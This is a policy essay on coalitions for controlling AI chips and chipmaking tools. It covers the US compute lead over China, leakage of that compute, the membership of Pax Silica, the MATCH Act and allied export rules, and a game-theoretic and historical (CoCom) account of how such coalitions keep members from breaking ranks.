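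Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use them for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between countries. That seems unconvincing, since the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another but can be far from the engineers. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. The American remote access rule of November 2026 targets this kind of renting but is too new to have shown results.

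### Whether the lead will last

The most confident view is that China can't catch up in chips this decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's newer figures show a smaller gap, with 13 times Huawei's 2026 output equal to half of Nvidia's for the same year, but they still support the conclusion. Much of Huawei's current production depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and with Chinese HBM alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Parrack adds that quantity would matter even if both countries had equally good models, because the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

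Others accept that the lead is large but think China benefits from too much of the compute behind it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, nearly nine times the power Epoch AI attributes to Horinger's working AI buildings. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how China can benefit without smuggling. Cloud companies run Chinese models on American chips for their customers, so compute counted as American helps Chinese developers win users.

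A third camp thinks that electricity and factories will decide who leads in AI. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that stopping chip leaks would not fix a deeper problem of competitiveness. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. China is also the largest trader in the goods that AI needs, with 18% of world trade in them, according to Allianz Trade. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have 21%, but South Korea and Japan account for only 9%.

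This argument is stronger for running models than for training them. Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's upcoming 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar if it sells for about $20,000. The gap in usable HBM should also narrow to a factor of 11 by 2028.

But China already has the electricity, and its largest known data centres are still a small fraction of the size of Colossus 2. It lacks chips, and it can't make the best ones without its own EUV machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030. Until then, the evidence best fits the middle view, that the members have a large lead but some of it leaks to China. A coalition would therefore gain more from stopping the leaks and keeping the countries that make the machines and memory in the coalition than from adding ten more members'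 data centres.

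## Choosing the members

A coalition that wants to stop leaks and keep the makers of chipmaking machines and memory chips inside will find that some useful partners aren't democracies. The Netherlands is both useful and democratic. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has capital, gas and ports, but a hereditary ruler governs each of its seven emirates. Planners therefore have to choose between a club of democracies and a broader group of partners who each bring something the others lack, and Pax Silica has chosen the broader group.

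### What an extra member adds and costs

Some new members add more to an alliance than others. A ban on selling a machine works only if every country that makes the machine takes part, so the last of these countries to join adds the most, and a country that makes none adds nothing to the ban. Such a country may still help in another way, for example by searching containers in a port that chip smugglers use.

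The drawbacks of adding members grow more steadily. Suppose members decide unanimously and each has a 95% chance of accepting any given proposal, whatever the others think. Seven members would agree on about 70% of proposals, and 25 members on only 28%. The risk of leaks also grows. If each member has a 2% chance per year of letting an important secret or shipment get out, a group of seven has a 13% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a group of 25 has a 40% chance. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a larger group would still find it harder to agree and to keep secrets.

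A coalition can lose its claim to stand for democracy by admitting a single undemocratic member. Nine democracies and one absolute monarchy are not a democratic coalition, and admitting a second monarchy does little further damage to the claim. The decision to admit the first undemocratic member therefore deserves the most thought.

### How Pax Silica grew

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven first signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also includes the Netherlands and the UAE, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* gives a total of eleven. Seven is probably right,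 because the Netherlands and the UAE attended the launch but signed later.

Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD attended the launch as guests. Taiwan's position is awkward because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Qatar signed before Canada did, even though Canada is a stable democracy with minerals and hydropower and would meet almost any membership criteria.

Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. Some Indian commentators saw it as a "club" whose insiders could use chokepoints in the chip supply chain against others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The State Department had always presented it as an initiative about AI more than chips. That description suits India better, since India controls few of those chokepoints.

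The largest expansion came at the second summit, in Washington on 25 June. The European Commission signed for the EU, and *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) lists eight other new signatories: Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. Helberg, who runs the initiative, had expected a total of 24. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) reports that the State Department's own list had ten new signatories rather than nine, which fits ITIF's count of 25 by August.

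The Dutch signature was the most valuable of these to a coalition that wants to deny China technology, because of ASML. The European Commission joined for other reasons, saying in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the partnership would create opportunities for European business and contribute to the EU's own technological sovereignty. France, by contrast, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao relays in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

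Governments could also sign a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity at the summit without joining Pax Silica. The 35 that did so favoured growth over strict regulation of AI.

In November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. But on 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's attack on the "exclusive small circle", still put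 the number of US partners at nine, so the four had probably not signed by then. If so, the signatories include two Gulf monarchies but not the Netherlands, which makes EUV machines, or Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

| Text | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains, investment and economic security |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | 35 | Growth-friendly AI policy |
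| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

### What a signature commits a member to

The founding declaration, which NE Global printed in full, imposes almost no duties. Its signatories "encourage", "seek", "believe" and "intend". The closest they come to a promise is to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also "seek" to use only information networks free of control by unnamed countries "of concern". The declaration has no voting rule and no procedure for expelling a member, and it mentions neither democracy nor human rights. According to Tao, the European Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding.

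The San Francisco Declaration covers far more goods and places. According to 凤凰网, its "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and raw materials used to make them, and its "critical infrastructure" ranges from ports and power systems to digital platforms. But the signatories did not agree on a common control list or a binding export regime. Some EU governments worry that such broad terms could limit their freedom to regulate. That worry is reasonable, because a government that signs can't tell which sales its partners will later ask it to stop.

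Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. On 26 March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or officials had spent. Even the full $250 million would cover at most a fortieth of the cost of one chip factory, by CNAS's 2020 estimate.

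The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a scheme to move AI goods through customs faster. Helberg announced it in June, with Panama as the starting point. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes advance approval, cargo checks and AI risk assessments for shipments between trusted partners. The United States committed $50 million to it, according to ANI's *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

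In August the State Department invited bids of up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", giving applicants eight days. It looks like the same scheme under another name, because it has the same functions and also starts in Panama. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the award. Governments had also not settled who may see the shipping data, or how a wrongly flagged company can get the error corrected. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but a broad strategy might not show who received the money.

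ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* suggested that the initiative should have some investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals or projects under construction by its first anniversary in December 2026. By mid-November the ten San Francisco signatories had proposed working groups.

Membership can cause political trouble at home even without binding duties. Maxwell reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Critics feared that the hub would weaken Manila's jurisdiction over its own territory, and Helberg answered them in an interview with Seth, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (2026). A government that loses such a dispute may have to withdraw from the project, regardless of what it has signed.

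### The case for a club of democracies

Supporters of a democratic club usually argue first that democracies are easier to trust. Members of an AI coalition share information about suppliers, smuggling routes and sometimes models, and a government with independent courts and a free press finds it harder to cheat in secret. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* makes a related argument for technology networks built on shared principles.

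However, shared principles have not made democracies agree on policy. A week after the EU joined Pax Silica, an EU official told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". When the United States cut off access to Anthropic's best models that June, it made no exception for democracies. The main benefit democracies offer one another is advance warning of policy changes. For example, a partner can read about a Dutch dispute over export licences in the newspapers well before the Dutch government changes its policy.

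Human rights are a second reason to be selective. A government can use chips and models to watch its own people, so a coalition that supplies an autocracy may be equipping its police. Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression would keep such governments out. The best counterargument is that an excluded autocracy will buy from China, while partners can attach conditions to what they sell to a member. But Pax Silica's declaration contains no such conditions. Unless individual export licences include them, supporters of a democratic club have the better argument on human rights.

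They also expect democracies to be more durable partners, because a monarch can reverse a policy without asking anyone. But voters can also reverse a policy. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked whether other countries should rely on President Trump's policies when they "might not have staying power". A commitment probably lasts longer when a legislature has written it into law, and no Pax Silica declaration has required members to pass such a law.

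### The case for useful partners

Helberg's argument for a broad membership starts from geography. Gizmodo reported that he told Politico partners could block the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, by denying China the chance to buy ports, highways and logistics corridors. That requires the cooperation of the countries that own the ports, whatever their form of government. Panama has a canal, Kazakhstan has minerals and Qatar has gas. Gulf state funds also have a lot of money to invest, and ORF America names Mubadala of the UAE as an expected investor, alongside SoftBank of Japan and Temasek of Singapore.

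Of these assets, ports best justify membership, because only the local customs service can search a container. But the war with Iran halted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, so a Gulf port is less secure than it appears.

An investor needs a contract rather than membership in the alliance, and a state fund may expect information or influence in return for its money. A data centre has to be near the cheap energy it uses, which puts it under the local ruler's law.

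Minerals are the weakest reason to admit a country, because a long-term contract can secure them without membership. A government that joined for the investment may also accept an offer from another coalition. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese President Xi Jinping launched in July. As of August, it was the only country known to have joined both, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*.

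US officials reacted by drafting a letter to the 35 signatories of the Declaration on AI Opportunity. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, adding that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with rival initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. Reuters could not find out when they would send the letter or whether they would change it first. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Pax Silica* that the letter is an attempt to make up for the framework's lack of binding force.

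An exclusivity rule would make membership more meaningful but the coalition smaller. Bremmer, who considers Pax Silica "good" and "overdue", objects to tying it to a choice between the United States and China because many governments already fear depending too much on Washington. Exclusivity also seems too much to ask of a government to which the United States has promised only investment opportunities. The rule would be easier to defend for members that receive restricted chips or confidential plans.

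### An admission test

Four questions cover most of what a planner needs to know about a candidate:

1. Which missing input or smuggling route would the country deal with, and could an existing member do it instead?
2. Do its laws and customs service allow it to stop a shipment, and has it done so when that cost money?
3. What would it lose by working with the rival as well?
4. Could the other members defend to their own voters what its government may do with the technology?

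A country with a poor answer to the first question has no reason to be in the coalition. Doubts about the second or third should keep it away from confidential control plans, though it can still take part in building projects. Doubts about the fourth should limit what the other members send it, and should keep it out altogether if the coalition calls itself democratic.

The UAE has a good answer to the first question. Its delegation to the June summit included the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Other countries could also provide capital, but only the UAE can search warehouses in Dubai.

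The United Arab Emirates' enforcement record is mixed. In 2024 G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. That October, the United States sanctioned Emirati firms, among many others, for supplying Russia's war industry.

The UAE has not promised exclusive loyalty either. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, described the country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He also wants trusted partners to help shape export controls instead of having the controls imposed on them. That is a fair request, but a country with extensive business ties to China would probably use that influence to weaken some of the controls.

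The fourth question is the hardest for the UAE. Its citizens can't vote its rulers out, and the authorities imprison critics and run extensive surveillance. A coalition could sensibly admit the UAE for investment, shipping and customs work while keeping it out of the group that drafts control lists. The UAE should get advanced chips only under licences that restrict their use. Much the same applies to Qatar, which mainly offers gas and capital.

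India fills fewer gaps than its size suggests. It has many chip designers and a huge market that could give members' companies customers outside China, but it doesn't lead any of the main steps in making AI chips.

On enforcement, India already has an export control list that partners can work with, because in 2017 it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of arms and goods with military uses. The American sanctions of October 2024 included Indian firms. India's border dispute with China gives it its own reason to limit Chinese technology, but it buys Russian oil and belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia.

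Indian voters do remove governments, and courts sometimes rule against the government. But officials shut down the internet during unrest more often than those of any other democracy. India is a good full member for joint building and for setting rules, provided its partners don't expect it to adopt every restriction. A coalition that only wants to keep chipmaking tools from China doesn't need India or the UAE.

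## Agreeing on controls over chipmaking tools

A coalition that wants to keep chipmaking tools from China needs the Netherlands and Japan. American firms lead in several kinds of chipmaking machine, but none sells the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, send one to China, so Chinese chipmakers depend on the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They particularly want the best of these, immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. ASML sells most immersion machines, and Nikon of Japan is its only established competitor.

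A factory can expose the same layer several times with an immersion DUV machine to print finer patterns than the machine could make in one pass. This method is slow and spoils more chips, but SMIC, China's largest foundry, used it to make the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's 2023 flagship phone.

Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean silicon wafers, so if only American firms stopped selling such machines, a Chinese factory could often buy a Japanese one instead. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) likewise depend on South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung.

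### How the allied rules came about

The United States acted first and alone when, on 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for American tools and parts going to Chinese plants that make advanced processors or memory. It also required "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence before helping those plants. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling.

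Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but never published it. Each ally then wrote its own rules. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list, effective 23 July, covering chipmaking steps from cleaning to inspection. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment. Neither set of rules named China.

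The Dutch rules left out two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also make advanced chips with repeated exposures. BIS brought them under US law that October by changing its *de minimis* rule. US export controls normally don't cover a foreign machine bound for China if American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. For these two models, BIS lowered the threshold to zero when the buyer was an advanced chip plant, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands listed both models in September 2024, and ASML has since applied to the Dutch government for licences to export them.

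Chinese buyers used the time to stock up. In the first half of 2024 China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

On 2 December 2024 BIS controlled another 24 types of tool, restricted sales to 140 more companies and extended the foreign direct product rule to many tools made abroad. It exempted 33 countries from this extension, including Japan and the Netherlands, reasoning that they had similar controls or would adopt them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. Six weeks later the Dutch government announced controls on more measuring and inspection equipment, starting in April 2025.

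### Korean memory and Korean plants

The December 2024 rules also required a licence to send HBM to China, wherever the memory was made. BIS set the technical threshold low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. The rule treats memory already packaged with a processor as part of that processor. Since Korean factories use American tools, BIS could apply the control to SK Hynix and Samsung without waiting for a Korean law.

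Both companies also needed American permission to run their own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. The October 2022 rules would have cut these plants off from American tools, so BIS gave the companies a one-year authorisation, which it replaced with an open-ended one in October 2023. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the open-ended authorisation at the end of the year, and in December it granted annual approvals for 2026 instead.

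South Korea had three different arrangements in just over three years without changing its own policy. Factory owners plan equipment purchases several years ahead, so annual approval gives Washington a great deal of influence over Samsung and SK Hynix. It also gives Seoul reason to doubt that cooperation will bring lasting permission.

### Where the national rules differ

Each government's export control list mostly covers tools its own firms make. This leaves a gap when one country lists a type of tool and a firm in another country sells a substitute. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add an item and enforce the rule the same day, while the Japanese and Dutch governments usually give notice first.

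The United States also restricts sales by customer. Suppliers may need a licence to sell even ordinary equipment to a plant that makes advanced chips or a company on the American Entity List. Japan and the Netherlands have no equivalent list of Chinese chipmakers, so a Japanese tool that Japan does not control can go to a plant that could not buy the American version. A company can also get around controls on particular plants by buying a machine for an older production line and moving it to an advanced one. A ban on sales to the whole country removes that problem, but it also stops sales to factories that only make chips for cars and washing machines.

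Components are another gap in the controls. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura need foreign valves, pumps and optics to build machines that could replace imported ones. American rules restrict sales of many parts to these firms, while allied rules mostly cover complete machines.

The last gap is servicing. Suppose SMIC bought an NXT:1980i in 2021 for a plant in Shanghai that now makes 7-nanometre chips. No Dutch rule prevented that sale. The simplified table shows which permissions the plant's suppliers would need today.

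| What the plant wants | American rules | Dutch rules | Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second NXT:1980i | BIS leaves the decision to the Dutch | Licence needed | Not covered, though Nikon's advanced immersion machines are |
| A spare part made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed if the part is listed and leaves from the EU | Not covered |
| A repair by an American engineer | Licence needed | No licence for the work itself | Not covered |
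| A repair by a Dutch engineer | Generally not covered | No licence for the work itself, but listed software and technical data need one | Not covered |
| A Tokyo Electron machine to coat wafers for the scanner | Japan is exempt from the FDPR extension | Not covered | No licence if it is built for DUV, since the list covers coating machines for EUV |

The most important control is on servicing by Dutch engineers. Lithography machines need frequent calibration and new parts, so a plant that lost ASML's support would probably see its output fall. Unlike an export ban, which only affects future purchases, a servicing ban would also affect the machines that Chinese buyers stockpiled while the allies were negotiating.

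### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close all these gaps at once. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) begins with diplomacy. US officials would have 60 days to list the tools and Chinese facilities that matter. Meanwhile, they would ask every allied country that makes such tools to control them across China and to refuse all relevant exports and servicing to the listed facilities. Allies would not have to copy the American rules, since controls "having the same practical effect" would also count.

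Once the president signed the bill, officials would have 150 days to certify that every allied supplier country had complied or give Congress a list of those that had not. The United States would then apply its own controls to tools, components and servicing from the listed countries. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to match.

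The backstop is a much wider version of the FDPR. It covers foreign items that contain any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably made or designed with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. BIS could also control a foreign machine indirectly, by restricting how its maker uses essential American parts.

The bill covers every immersion DUV machine regardless of its precision, which would end the argument over particular ASML models. It also names some etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in HBM. Officials could add other tools if no country of concern makes comparable ones in large numbers. That condition should limit the sales that allied firms lose to Chinese competitors.

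Some of the listed facilities don't make advanced chips. The definition covers any plant that Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, along with many of their joint ventures and research partners.

The bill would exempt foreign-owned plants in China from the new controls if they existed when it became law and remained foreign-owned. The exemption would cover Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing factories, but it would not restore their open-ended authorisation.

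An ally that adopted matching controls later could ask officials to lift the American ones, but the text says only that they "may" do so. If officials then concluded that the ally had weakened its own rules, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. The law would expire after five years.

The main change since April is that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement for US permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The April text already used licences but told officials to refuse them, so the change probably lets officials approve some applications. That would matter a great deal to ASML, but the US government would still make the decision. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) still described the bill as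 barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold.

### The bill's route through Congress

In July, members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Sponsors often attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

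The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking machines, looked unlikely to become law until November, when new revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore revived it. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the revelations weakened Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had persuaded the Trump administration to go easy on export controls.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. The negotiators had still not published the combined text a day later. Congress had not passed it by 7 December, when Darroch reported that a vote was due later that month.

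The two companion bills deal with finished chips:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this. It also accepts periodic audits as one method without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

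### What each side argues

The bill's sponsors think the allies have had enough time to match the American rules. More than four years after the first of those rules, Dutch engineers can still repair machines in China that American engineers are barred from servicing. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). That overstates the case, because Chinese factories already have hundreds of foreign machines and make many of their own chips. But their reliance on foreign machines is a good reason to care about servicing.

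American toolmakers want their foreign competitors to face the same export rules they do. If they lose Chinese orders to a Japanese firm, China still gets the equipment and the American companies have less money for research. Looser American rules could also achieve equal treatment, but the MATCH Act would tighten other countries' rules instead.

The Dutch government's concern is who decides its export policy. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma. He had visited Washington in June and planned to return in December. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the June trip as the second cabinet visit about the bill in a short period. The Dutch lower house wrote directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) called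 an unusual step for a parliament. The cabinet then announced its own letter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

Sjoerdsma told parliament that these restrictions go much too far, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). He does not reject controls in principle, and the Netherlands has tightened its own several times. He also has a commercial reason to object, since ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that if the bill passes, the Dutch plan both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU.

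Asking the White House not to enforce the law might work. Reiners expects it to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law, and President Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. But ASML would then depend on each new administration's attitude, and a customer might hesitate to buy a machine that the next president could stop ASML from repairing.

The EU supports the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own firms to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

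He also called European controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Leakage means that someone gets a controlled machine illegally, but the MATCH Act is mainly about machines and repairs that Dutch and Japanese firms can legally sell, so the sponsors' concern would remain even if he is right. The allies disagree mainly over how much to control, and better enforcement of the existing lists would not settle that.

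Japan faces the same deadline as the Netherlands, and the bill would cover Tokyo Electron as well as Nikon. Japan's government has preferred to add items to a list that applies to all countries, which lets it tighten controls without naming China. A law requiring a policy of refusing China would take away that option. Japan also has reason to fear retaliation, because its manufacturers need Chinese minerals.

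South Korea's main interest is keeping its companies' factories in China supplied, which the exemption for foreign-owned plants largely allows. But Korean firms also make chipmaking equipment, so South Korea could count as an allied supplier and have to match the controls.

China calls the bill "long-arm jurisdiction". In April its State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully applied outside their own territory. China might therefore penalize a company for obeying an American servicing rule. Reiners thinks China would probably punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with the United States. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, the restrictions also hurt European companies.

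### Persuasion, exemption and compulsion

The United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their first controls. Japan's took effect 289 days after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch ones after 329 days. Both governments could defend the controls at home as their own policy, and both have kept and extended them. But relying on persuasion meant a narrower list of controlled tools and gave Chinese firms most of a year to buy them.

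Exempting allies that adopt matching controls worked faster for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The American rule took effect a month after BIS announced it, and less than ten months later the Dutch replaced it with their own, which kept the restriction in place and returned licensing decisions to The Hague. The effect of the December 2024 exemptions is harder to judge, because the Dutch may already have been preparing the controls that followed in January.

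Compulsion has been the least productive so far, though Congress hasn't yet passed the law that would test it. The Dutch joined Pax Silica in June partly hoping to convince Congress that more curbs on ASML were unnecessary, according to Darroch, but joining restricted no sales. The threat of compulsion has also united several European governments that agree on little else about China. If the act passes, it could produce a wider ban on paper within 150 days than persuasion achieved in four years. Enforcing it would still require Dutch and Japanese cooperation, since BIS can't easily see what ASML engineers do in Shanghai.

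Under the MATCH Act, as under the 2023 rule, the American controls can end once an ally adopts its own. But the 2023 rule made this automatic, and the dispute then concerned two models of chipmaking tool. The MATCH Act would require an ally to accept a ban on much more equipment and stop its firms from honouring service contracts, and American officials would still decide whether to lift their controls. Lifting them automatically would give the Netherlands and Japan more reason to adopt matching controls.

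The deadline is also too short for governments that have to write new rules. Japan took 177 days to put its controls into force after the January 2023 understanding, and the Netherlands took 217, even though the politics were already settled. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one.

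## Keeping members in step

A country that has agreed to restrict sales to China can still gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose a sale would earn a member a profit p and do the coalition damage worth L, and that the member itself would bear a share s of that damage. The member gains by selling whenever

p > s × L

even if L is far larger than p. Take a machine that would bring the seller's country €100 million in profit and cost all the members together €1 billion in lost security. If the country bears 5% of the damage, it loses €50 million and comes out €50 million ahead, while its partners lose €950 million. Economists call this free-riding, because the seller still enjoys the protection of its partners' restrictions without bearing a share of the cost.

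Other suppliers make the temptation stronger. If there is a probability q that another firm would fill the order anyway, refusing prevents only part of the damage, and the member gains by selling when

p > s × (1 − q) × L

If q is 80%, the country in the example expects its sale to cost it €10 million instead of €50 million. If q is 100%, any profit justifies the sale.

Buyers keep placing orders, though, so a member also has to consider how its partners will respond. Game theorists model this with two suppliers who decide each year whether to refuse a buyer. If both refuse, each gets a payoff of 3. If both sell, each gets 1. If only one sells, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Within a single year, a supplier gets more by selling, whatever the other does.

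Now suppose that each supplier refuses as long as the other does, but sells every year once the other has sold. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Refusing every year is worth 3/(1 − d). Selling brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Refusing is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. More generally, cooperation can last if d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from selling alone, R from both refusing and P from both selling. A government that expects to lose the next election, or doubts that the coalition will survive, has a low d. Small changes to the example raise the threshold considerably:

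| Change to the example | Lowest d at which refusing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The rival offers good terms to anyone who leaves, so P rises from 1 to 2 | 0.67 |
| The buyer pays much more, so T rises from 5 to 9 | 0.75 |
| The partner needs five years to discover a sale instead of one | 0.87 |

The punishment in this model also hurts whoever carries it out. If a Dutch firm sold China a banned machine, Japan could retaliate by selling one too, but China would then have two machines. Real coalitions have therefore looked for penalties that fall mainly on the seller.

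### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the Cold War committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, lasted 44 years, which makes it the best available test of this reasoning. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how its members managed to cooperate. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described how CoCom worked while its members still kept that secret.

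The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg started CoCom on 1 January 1950. Eight more countries had joined by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan. The founders probably never wrote their agreement down. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

Members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses. They argued constantly about the industrial list, which included computers and machine tools, and rarely about the other two. Their representatives met every week in Paris to consider requests to sell listed items as exceptions, and any member could veto a request.

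In practice, members approved almost all requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those 31 cases. Firms may not have bothered to submit hopeless requests, so the approval rate probably makes the system look laxer than it was. But the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and the United States, the strictest member, made about half of the requests in that decade. Its firms led in computers, which needed exceptions most often.

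A government could also defy a refusal by invoking its national interest. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee.

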